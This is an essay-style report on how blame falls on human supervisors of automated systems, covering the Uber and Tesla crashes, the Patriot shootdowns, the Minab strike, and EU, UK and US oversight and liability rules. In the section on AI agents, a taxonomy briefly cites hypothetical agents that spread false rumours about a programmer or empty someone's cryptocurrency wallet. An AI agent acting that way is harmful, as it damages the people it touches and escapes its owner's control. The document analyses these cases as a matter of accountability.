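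Ten days after the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an amount the daughter said was in the low millions of dollars. It later settled with Herzberg's parents and son. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, and Uber then laid off its Tempe staff, including Vasquez. Some employees were surprised that no senior manager lost a job over the crash. A month after prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, investors put $1 billion into its self-driving division.

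### Whether Vasquez was a crumple zone

The argument that Vasquez was a moral crumple zone depends on who had the best opportunity to prevent the crash. Green compares the time and knowledge each party had. Uber had months to design its tests and could have read decades of research on how badly people monitor reliable machines. Vasquez was on her 73rd trip around the same route. Experts cited in the University of York's *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?* thought a person in her position could concentrate for 10 to 30 minutes at most, and she had been on public roads for 39 minutes. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts drivers and their supervisors when drivers look away for several seconds.

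Uber also influenced how the authorities understood the crash, because investigators needed the company to interpret its proprietary data. Three days after the crash, Uber's representatives told police and federal officials that the system had recognised Herzberg and that avoiding her had been Vasquez's job. A program manager, worried that Vasquez would take too much of the blame, later phoned the lead detective and described Uber as "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

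Accounts differ on when the press began to blame the driver. MIT Technology Review, which applies Elish's idea to the crash, reports that headlines first blamed Uber, then turned to the driver within days. Wired dates the shift to about three months after the crash, when police released the evidence about *The Voice*. If Wired is right, journalists were responding to new evidence about her conduct, which is a better reason to blame her than the need for a culprit. But Tempe's police chief had said almost immediately that Uber was probably not at fault, and had not ruled out charges against the driver.

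The phone evidence is also the main argument against calling her a crumple zone. Her controls worked, the street lights were on, and Uber had trained her to look out for jaywalkers. Starting a video is a deliberate choice, unlike a lapse of attention. Her phone began streaming at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the monotony of that night's drive can't explain why she started it. Green would answer that 72 uneventful trips had taught her it was safe to look away. This explains why the risk seemed small to her, but she could still have foreseen it, since a poster in Uber's garage warned drivers about their phones. If she was reading work messages, as her lawyers said, she had a somewhat better excuse.

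Vasquez seems to have had a substantial share of the control and deserved substantial blame. Three years of probation is not a harsh sentence for inattentive driving that killed someone, so it's hard to argue that the court also punished her for Uber's mistakes. But the treatment of everyone else was disproportionate. Uber's managers had disabled the Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second driver, either of which might have saved Herzberg, and none of them was charged. Vasquez also suffered outside court. Newspapers publicised her old criminal record, strangers online insulted her for being transgender, and a fast-food restaurant told her to apply again once her legal trouble was over.

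### Two drivers using Tesla's Autopilot

Uber paid Vasquez to supervise its system, while Tesla's customers supervise Autopilot in their own cars. Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road constantly.

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit another car, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Riad probably had longer to act than Vasquez, because the end of the freeway and the traffic light were fixed features of the road. Evidence at a preliminary hearing indicated that he had a hand on the steering wheel but had not braked in the six minutes before the crash.

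In 2022, California prosecutors charged Riad with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of a driver using a partly automated system. Riad pleaded no contest. A judge sentenced him to two years of probation in 2023 and later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

A civil jury in Florida divided the blame in a similar case. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

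In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla was to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of about $129 million in compensatory damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

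The percentages are a better measure of Tesla's share of responsibility than the $243 million total, because more than four-fifths of the total is punitive damages. In the surveys by Awad and colleagues, respondents gave the human supervisor between 51% and 56% of the blame when person and machine both failed. McGee got 67%, but he had done more than fail to intervene. He was pressing the accelerator while looking at the floor, so his share of the blame does not clearly exceed his share of the control.

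Tesla's share of the blame depended partly on what it had led drivers to believe. Tesla objected to jurors hearing Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, but Electrek (2026) argues that the claims were fair evidence because Tesla had used them for years to sell the feature. Drivers have a partial excuse for relying too much on a system if its manufacturer encouraged them to overestimate it.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July the Chamber and its allies asked the court to throw out the verdict, partly because they think it would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued the same day that Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to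 justify punitive damages.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict. Failing that, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million if applied to the compensation Tesla owes. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement, and dozens of similar cases are pending.

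Riad and McGee did much the same thing, but the outcomes for Tesla differed in large part because Riad's case was criminal and McGee's was civil. A prosecutor has to prove a particular defendant guilty beyond reasonable doubt. Injured people can sue everyone who may have contributed, and have good reason to include a company that can pay. The civil jury could also assign each party a percentage of the fault, which the criminal court could not do.

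### Patriot missiles in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft on their own side. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and classifies them as aircraft or various kinds of missile. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operators stop it. In semi-automatic mode, the operators have to order each launch.

On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, apparently heading straight for the battery. The battery also received no reply to its signal for identifying friendly aircraft.

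The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, wrote that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. That is twice as long as the hospital analyst had, but the US Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered general threats rather than those they would meet in Iraq, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they had less contact with their headquarters than usual. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. The board described firing as the crew's decision, so the case is closer to an approval rule than a veto.

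The second shootdown is a better example of a veto. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after the system classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander had ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, and the battery, which was in automatic mode, then fired. If so, the people in charge thought they would still get to decide whether to fire, but making the launchers ready had removed the last obstacle to a launch.

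The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but few missiles came in Iraq. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while the Iraqi air force stayed on the ground, so almost everything in the sky was friendly and crews had reason to doubt an alarm. The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

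Neither the British board's published findings nor the panel's report named anyone the US Army had punished. Armies often discipline people privately, so this doesn't rule out a reprimand. But the operators did not become public culprits, even though they had formal authority to stop the launches and three people had died. Much of the criticism in both reviews concerned the training and the design.

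### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. According to KEYT, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Bloomberg later reported that at least 123 children died.

American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. The Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, said his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that humans had approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon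 Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

If those statements are accurate, the military was working under an approval rule, but a sound approval still depended on accurate information. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site, although it had been a school for years. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school. An average of more than 1,000 targets a day is about one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so each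 target could get more time than that, but the pace makes a careful check of each building's history less likely. Whoever approved this target may have approved something quite different from what happened, like the pilots who consented to cockpit changes they had misunderstood.

People disagree about how much the AI mattered. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that the early speculation blaming AI was wrong. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) compared the Minab strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake".

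In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays Bloomberg's report that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline exaggerates, since AI is only one of the four causes listed and the criticism concerns how people used it. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The officials and Palantir could both be right, because people can rely too much on software that is working as designed.

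Nobody has yet been publicly held accountable for the strike. In March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, the military opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with planners, commanders and those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and called for accountability. The investigation's findings reached the regional command in April, but an official told CNN that the military needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

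More than 120 days after the Iran school strike, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor released the findings of the probe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek, and the published accounts name no one it has disciplined or charged.

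The earlier strikes suggest that this outcome can be explained without AI. Six months after the 2015 strike, the military announced administrative discipline for 16 people but no criminal charges, and it punished nobody for the 2021 strike. More than six months have already passed since Minab without an announcement. The explanation given to CNN also resembles a responsibility gap more than a crumple zone, because it spreads the mistakes over so many people and years that no individual stands out.

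### Supervisors, makers and nobody

| Case | Chance to prevent the harm | Publicly known punishment | Who paid money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | 2 to 4 seconds, for a driver watching the road | Vasquez: three years' probation | Uber |
| Tesla, Gardena | Probably longer, for a driver watching the road | Riad: two years' probation | Riad |
| Tesla, Key Largo | Good, for a driver watching the road | Tesla: punitive damages, under appeal | McGee; Tesla, if it loses its appeal |
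| Patriot, the Tornado | About a minute, with a wrong classification | Nobody | No payment reported |
| Minab | Poor, if the approver saw only the database entry | Nobody so far | No payment reported |

The supervisors whom courts punished in these cases had each broken a simple rule. Vasquez was not watching the road, and Riad ran a red light. The Patriot crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and the people who approved the Minab strike may have had no specific reason to doubt the database. This fits the experiments by Meier and colleagues, in which observers blamed whichever party had broken a norm.

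An employer can benefit, perhaps without meaning to, from a rule that supervisors must pay attention at all times. Nobody can do that for hours, so almost every supervisor will have broken the rule when an accident happens. If a hospital required its analyst to examine every countdown, she would break the rule on her first night.

Makers paid when victims or their families could make a claim against a company with money. Uber settled quickly, which limited the cost and avoided a trial. The Florida jury held a maker partly responsible, and the French court convicted both Airbus and Air France over Flight 447. No outside court judged the military cases. The military trained the operators, ran the systems and investigated the results, and it has not publicly punished anyone in either case.

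Five cases, all of them famous, can't show how often any of this happens. The Tempe crash was the first in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and Riad's was probably the first felony case of its kind, so both attracted unusual attention from prosecutors and journalists. *Benavides* is well known because Tesla lost. Far fewer people remember the two Autopilot trials in 2023 in which California juries sided with Tesla. Vasquez and Riad never had full trials, so no jury weighed their conduct against the company's.

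The most common penalties may be the ones the public is least likely to hear about. Before the crash that killed Herzberg, Uber dismissed nine drivers for using their phones, and the public learned of it because of the investigation into her death. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Researchers could start from those reports and find out who lost a job, a licence or a lawsuit after each crash. There is no comparable public list of military strikes.

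## Rules that assign oversight and liability

Laws, policies and contracts determine in advance whose conduct will count as a violation after an accident. Rafaela Vasquez broke a rule that Uber had written for its drivers, but Uber broke no Arizona rule when it removed the second person from the car. Rules can also make supervisors more effective by requiring someone to give them enough time and information to judge, and the authority to act. Many rules assign supervisors the duty without mentioning the time they need to carry it out.

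### Oversight as a permit to use the machine

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. (He is not the Green who analysed the Tempe crash.) Of these documents, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two disputed American risk-assessment tools. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in some cases if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review".

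Ben Green found that, according to most research, people can't reliably do the checking required by policies on human oversight of algorithms. He argues that these policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because officials can defend them by pointing to the person who checks the output. Vendors and agencies can also shift accountability for any harm onto "lower-level human operators".

His claim about reliability fits the experiments described earlier, but an unreliable check can still be worth having. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a program that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages with no human involved. As Crootof, Kaminski and Price recount in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), an audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so human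 review may not explain the whole difference. An error rate of 44% is also too high for human review to justify trusting the program.

The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) reports more encouraging figures. Radiologists who read more than 32,000 scans with an AI tool overruled it about 2% of the time, and nearly nine in ten of those overrides were correct. But the figures don't include how many of the tool's errors the radiologists accepted, and human review has to catch those errors to work as a safeguard.

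The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, since nobody knows which agencies would have given up their algorithms if they couldn't have promised human oversight. It is most convincing where adding a person may exempt an agency from a rule. An agency that has a clerk sign each decision, for example, can argue that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Meanwhile, according to Tech Policy Press, human review is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, both in the White House's policy framework and in state bills.

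### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who require a human rarely explain what they want the human to do. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether the requirement works. They list nine possible roles, several of them unrelated to accuracy. The right-hand column below applies these roles to the hospital analyst with her thirty-second veto.

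| Role | Purpose | What the analyst would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | Time, and a sample of the traffic |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the whole system in an emergency | A working switch and signs of malfunction |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | Access to the program's grounds |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the people affected | Contact with patients |
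| Accountability | Take the liability or censure | Nothing during the countdown |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something, or represent human values | To be on shift |
| Friction | Slow the machine down | A longer window or an approval rule |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | A contract |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | Knowledge of the program and the wards |

Being answerable for harm can be a legitimate job. If a patient is harmed because a laboratory result was missing, the family should get an explanation from someone who can also change the program. The hospital's head of security could fill that role without seeing a countdown. The analyst is poorly suited to it because she can explain only what she did in her own thirty seconds.

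The corrective and accountability roles tend to fall to the same person. Crootof and colleagues observe that whoever checks for errors is usually the last person able to affect the outcome. A hospital can hire an analyst to correct the program, give her too little time to do it, and still blame her after an accident.

A ship's captain accepts responsibility for everything on board and has the power to match, but he can still be blamed for an accident when he lacked information about the ship's systems. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let one helmsman transfer steering to another without realizing it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed.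 The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Crootof and colleagues knew of no consequences for anyone who had developed or deployed the system.

### Competence without a clock in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides oversight duties between the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system safely. The supplier is also expected to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,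 authority and support. The newsletter *Responsibility Before Automation* turns these conditions into questions about what the person can see, what she can change, and what happens when she says no.

These articles cover information and authority well, but neither sets a minimum time for reviewing a decision. A supplier could argue that a stop button with a thirty-second countdown satisfies Article 14. A regulator could reply that people can't effectively oversee a decision they have no time to understand. That would be the better reading, but supervisors can't count on it until a regulator or court adopts it.

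The Act also leaves open, in most cases, whether human oversight means approval or veto. But when a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border work is exempt.

The World Economic Forum describes new AI laws in the EU, South Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere as holding individuals accountable for overseeing and overriding AI. This is misleading for the EU, because Articles 14 and 26 of its AI Act place duties on suppliers and users of AI, which are mostly organisations. Individuals could still suffer indirectly. For example, a hospital analyst who has a training certificate and written authority to overrule a program has less excuse for a mistake, and the hospital has records showing that it did its part. This is fair if the training helped her recognise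 false alarms, but if it only taught her how to override the program, the records protect only the hospital.

None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, including systems that sort emergency patients by urgency. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The hospital's security program might never be subject to these duties, because the Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from its category of safety components for critical infrastructure.

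### A driver who may look away

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is then immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. According to the think tank interface, responsibility for such offences moves to the manufacturer or software developer. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates crash victims and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

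Neither Vasquez nor the Tesla drivers would have had this immunity, because their cars depended on a human watching the road. The Act therefore removes one kind of crumple zone, in which a company sells a car as self-driving and then blames the customer for failing to control it, but it does little for people who supervise machines that need supervision.

The immunity also ends if an authorised car signals the user to take over and the set period for doing so runs out, whether or not she has taken the wheel. The signal must be one she can perceive, and the period must give her enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and be able to handle the situation if she doesn't respond.

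This is much better for the driver than a bare countdown, because the law requires the maker to provide both the time and a fallback. Its fairness depends on how regulators decide what is "long enough". A UN regulation on automated lane-keeping gives drivers at least ten seconds after the request to take over before the car begins stopping. That is plenty of time to grab the wheel, but someone who has been reading a book may need longer to work out why she has to. If regulators test only whether drivers take the wheel in time, they will repeat the mistake that Elish found in the certification of autopilots.

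### Why patients sue the doctor

Staff who use AI in English hospitals have no comparable immunity. Guidance from the National Health Service (NHS) in England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision, and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for a decision made with AI support. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue that this arrangement will make doctors absorb liability for recommendations they can't fully understand. Lawton heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, and the article's declaration of interests describes him as "a potential liability sink".

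In one example, a program recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The doctor may not know that the program is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. She can accept the recommendation or substitute her own judgment, which the program has probably already influenced. If the patient comes to harm, a lawyer has good reasons to claim that the doctor was negligent. Proving negligence takes less evidence than tracing the harm to a fault in the software. Her employer is also liable for her negligence at work, under a rule called vicarious liability, so the patient can be confident of getting paid.

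A claim against the software company is much harder. The patient would have to find and prove a defect in an opaque system. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product. The court assesses a product as it was when supplied, not as changed by later updates or learning. Producers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. A doctor found negligent could ask the company to contribute to the damages, but the company may have excluded this in its contract.

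Lawton and colleagues reason from legal doctrine and cite no English judgment against a doctor for relying on AI. The doctor rarely pays the damages herself, since her employer does, but she is still the one found at fault. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in such incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and that recovering by learning from the mistake is harder when nobody can explain how the machine made it.

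English law also weakens their argument, because a doctor is generally not negligent if she acted in a way that a responsible body of her colleagues would accept. If most diabetes specialists would have followed the same recommendation, she may well not be liable. But then her employer isn't vicariously liable either, and the patient needs another claim, such as one against the hospital for poor training. The same facts can make the doctor a crumple zone or leave the patient with nobody to sue, depending on how judges think a sensible doctor should treat a machine's advice.

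Changing the software could help more than changing the law. Lawton and colleagues suggest that the program should predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, without recommending any of them. The doctor would then discuss the options with the patient and make a decision she understands. The doctor would still be liable, but for her own judgment. This approach suits decisions that allow time for discussion, such as one about insulin, but not urgent ones, such as how to respond to a possible attack on a server.

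### The maker's liability in the EU

A new Product Liability Directive will remove several of these obstacles in EU countries from 9 December 2026. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the directive treats software as a product and makes the producer liable for defects without proof of fault, including defects that arise from what a system learns after its release. If the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

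Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* emphasises another presumption. The court must presume a causal link if a system is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty explaining how it caused the harm. This account understates the victim's burden, because she must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

Article 13 may be the most useful provision for supervisors. Under it, a producer's liability to the victim isn't reduced when someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. A company that sold a faulty detector therefore couldn't reduce a patient's compensation by pointing to an analyst who failed to press the button. It might still try to recover part of the money from the analyst's employer under national law.

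The directive covers only defects, and a bad veto window may not be one. A court could find the design defective if the vendor fixed the countdown at thirty seconds and left the traffic out of the notice. But if the hospital chose thirty seconds from a menu, the mistake was the hospital's, and the hospital isn't the producer. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but announced its withdrawal in February 2025. National negligence law still governs most claims against organisations that use AI badly.

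### "Good faith" in place of control

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) traces how American diplomats have defended this phrase, which is central to US weapons policy, in UN talks in Geneva. At a March 2026 session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

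The Americans argue that no single threshold could suit every weapon. A crew defending a ship against a swarm of drones can't deliberate for as long as an attack in a city requires. Existing law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected harm and take precautions. This argument has some force and resembles Wood's case for exercising control before launch. The directive also requires realistic testing and legal review, so it requires more of the people who build and approve a weapon than the phrase about judgment suggests.

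The proposed wording nevertheless changes what an investigator would look for, because good faith concerns a person's honesty and control concerns what she could do about the outcome. An officer who approved a strike after looking at an outdated database entry for a few seconds may have acted in good faith even though she had almost no chance of noticing the error. The word "care" could require more of her, but only if it covers the conditions in which she worked. The wording might therefore protect operators from unfair blame without giving them more control. The military would then be responsible for holding commanders to account, which it hasn't yet done publicly over Minab.

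The Lieber Institute article gives an example of how judgment erodes. Early in the Gaza war, Israeli operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, which reportedly had an error rate of 10%. At that pace, an operator could approve 180 targets in an hour, about 18 of them wrong. Each approval formally counted as human judgment. The article warns that the flexible American standard could also become a formality in a long war unless the military adds minimum review protocols, stricter controls for high-risk functions and systems that explain themselves better.

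### Naming an owner for an AI agent

Companies that sell AI have usually made their customers responsible for checking its output. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users to evaluate output, with human review as appropriate, before using or sharing it. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy required a qualified professional to review advice and decisions in high-risk fields such as medicine and law before they were shared or finalised.

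Such terms require the customer to approve output before it is used, which suits a chatbot because its answer waits on the screen. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that the chain of causes is short when someone asks a model to draft an email. An agent such as OpenClaw, however, runs on a schedule, remembers earlier sessions and sends messages on the user's behalf. A customer who lets it work overnight has skipped the review, and the vendor can point this out if something goes wrong. The contract gives the customer a duty to review but doesn't make the review feasible. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, adds that contractual limits on liability distance AI companies from the harm their products cause and make victims less likely to recover anything.

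*Acting with AI* proposes dividing liability according to the record of what the human and the agent did at each step. That would be fairer than blaming whoever clicked last, but it works less well when the user says nothing than when they give instructions, because a log can't show whether a silent user agreed.

The usual advice to companies is to name a responsible person. The consultancy Bain recommends that every action an agent takes "must trace back to the person who authorized it", who is accountable for what the agent does. Enterprise AI World's *Governing the Agents Before They Govern Us* recommends a named owner for each agent and contracts that clearly state what model providers will do when an agent causes harm.

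In September 2026, a panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group voted on how to regard agents. According to *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026), 72% of the 29 experts (about 21 people) agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." They did not vote on whether to name an owner. The recommendation to "Name a human accountable for every decision" came from Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe, who wrote up the results. They also recommended governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. An organisation may do no more than name someone, because that can be done in an afternoon, while sharing responsibility among several companies takes negotiation.

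An owner has real control over an agent if she can suspend it, change its permissions and demand better logs, but not if her name appears in a register only because her team uses it. SmarterArticles also describes interviews by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. Some had to explain decisions that an AI had already made, such as refusing a loan. One said that the system decides, but "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." The interviews show that a worker can be answerable for a decision without being able to veto it, but 16 interviews can't establish how common this is, and nobody interviewed the workers' managers.

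In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock describes a different way to find the responsible party, which he developed at Harvard with Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph. It sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how closely they answer to a responsible party.

| | Little danger | Great danger |
|---|---|---|
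| Clear owner | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot offers a discount the airline doesn't want to honour | Pit bull: a military AI system |
| No clear owner | Fox: an agent spreads false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code | Wolf: an agent empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

SmarterArticles summarises the idea as placing liability on whoever holds an AI agent's leash, but Weinstock is at least as interested in agents that no one controls. He suggests that a bank's website could refuse any agent without a "collar" identifying its owner, and he considers giving agents a legal status that would let people sue them.

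Comparing a supervised system to a dog mostly favours the supervisor. If the hospital's program causes harm, the hospital is in the position of the dog's owner, and the analyst is more like an employee who walks the dog. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the law firm Jones Walker discusses, when it rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. Ayres and Balkin (2024) also want the law to treat the people and companies that use AI as principals, who answer for what their agents do, and to hold them to objective standards of care.

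A carelessly drafted law could still make employees liable for AI agents they only supervise for their employer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous species is liable for the harm it does regardless of fault. One difficulty it raises is that AI may misbehave only sporadically, so a user could hardly know that her agent was dangerous. The Act also counts anyone who has an animal in their possession as its keeper, which could include a dog walker. A version for AI would have to specify that watching an agent for an employer doesn't count.

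### Four remedies and their costs

Immunity would protect supervisors most directly. A legislature could extend the British rule for self-driving cars to nurses, analysts and others who supervise systems too fast or opaque for them to check. But immune supervisors have less reason to watch, and there is some evidence that accountability reduces errors when people can see what they need to see. A narrower immunity could protect supervisors only when they had no fair chance to intervene. That would require working out after each accident what the supervisor could have done, which is the dispute immunity was supposed to avoid. Immunity also doesn't compensate injured people, so the law would have to give them a claim against someone else.

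Holding the maker liable provides that claim and puts the cost on a company that can redesign the product. Htin objects that liability without fault would act as a tax on innovation, could stifle open-source development, and fits badly with systems that change after release. He would instead presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless the developer can prove it followed a recognised safety standard.

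Makers may respond to heavier liability for automated decisions by adding more humans to the process. Lawton and colleagues note that medical software already reaches the market faster and more cheaply if the company presents it as support for a clinician's decision. Heavier liability would give companies another reason to sell "advice" and have a nurse give final approval. Article 13 of the EU directive limits how much this helps a maker whose product is defective, but a product that only advises may be harder to call defective.

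Other proposals put the burden on the organisation that deploys the system. Ben Green would require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to win public approval before starting. Htin would treat an organisation as negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities and training that person for the system's failures. He relies on a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or *B* < *P* × *L*.

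The formula can be applied to the hospital in the earlier illustration, where the analyst looked at half of the notices. Better notices that raised her recognition of false alarms from 60% to 90% would have prevented another 1.5 wrong disconnections a year. If a wrong disconnection does $20,000 of harm on average, the hospital should be willing to spend up to $30,000 a year on those notices. A court could make that calculation without asking where the analyst was looking on the night of the accident.

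Proving that oversight works takes more effort. Hardoon (2026), in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*, argues that human decision-makers should face the same rigorous standards as the AI. Suppose a regulator wanted good evidence that the hospital's analysts catch at least 90% of false alarms. The analysts would need to catch at least 29 without a miss, because people who catch exactly 90% would do that less than 5% of the time. With ten real errors a year, this would take almost three years. The hospital could plant 29 simulated false alarms in a few weeks, but frequent tests might make the analysts more alert than usual.

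Ben Green says an agency shouldn't use an algorithm if the human oversight fails the test. But a program can do more good than harm even if nobody catches its mistakes, so a strict rule could ban a system that saves lives because the person watching it adds little. The hospital might do better to keep the program, stop describing the analyst as its safeguard, and hold the managers responsible for its errors. It would need to justify that choice separately, since patients would be relying on the program alone.

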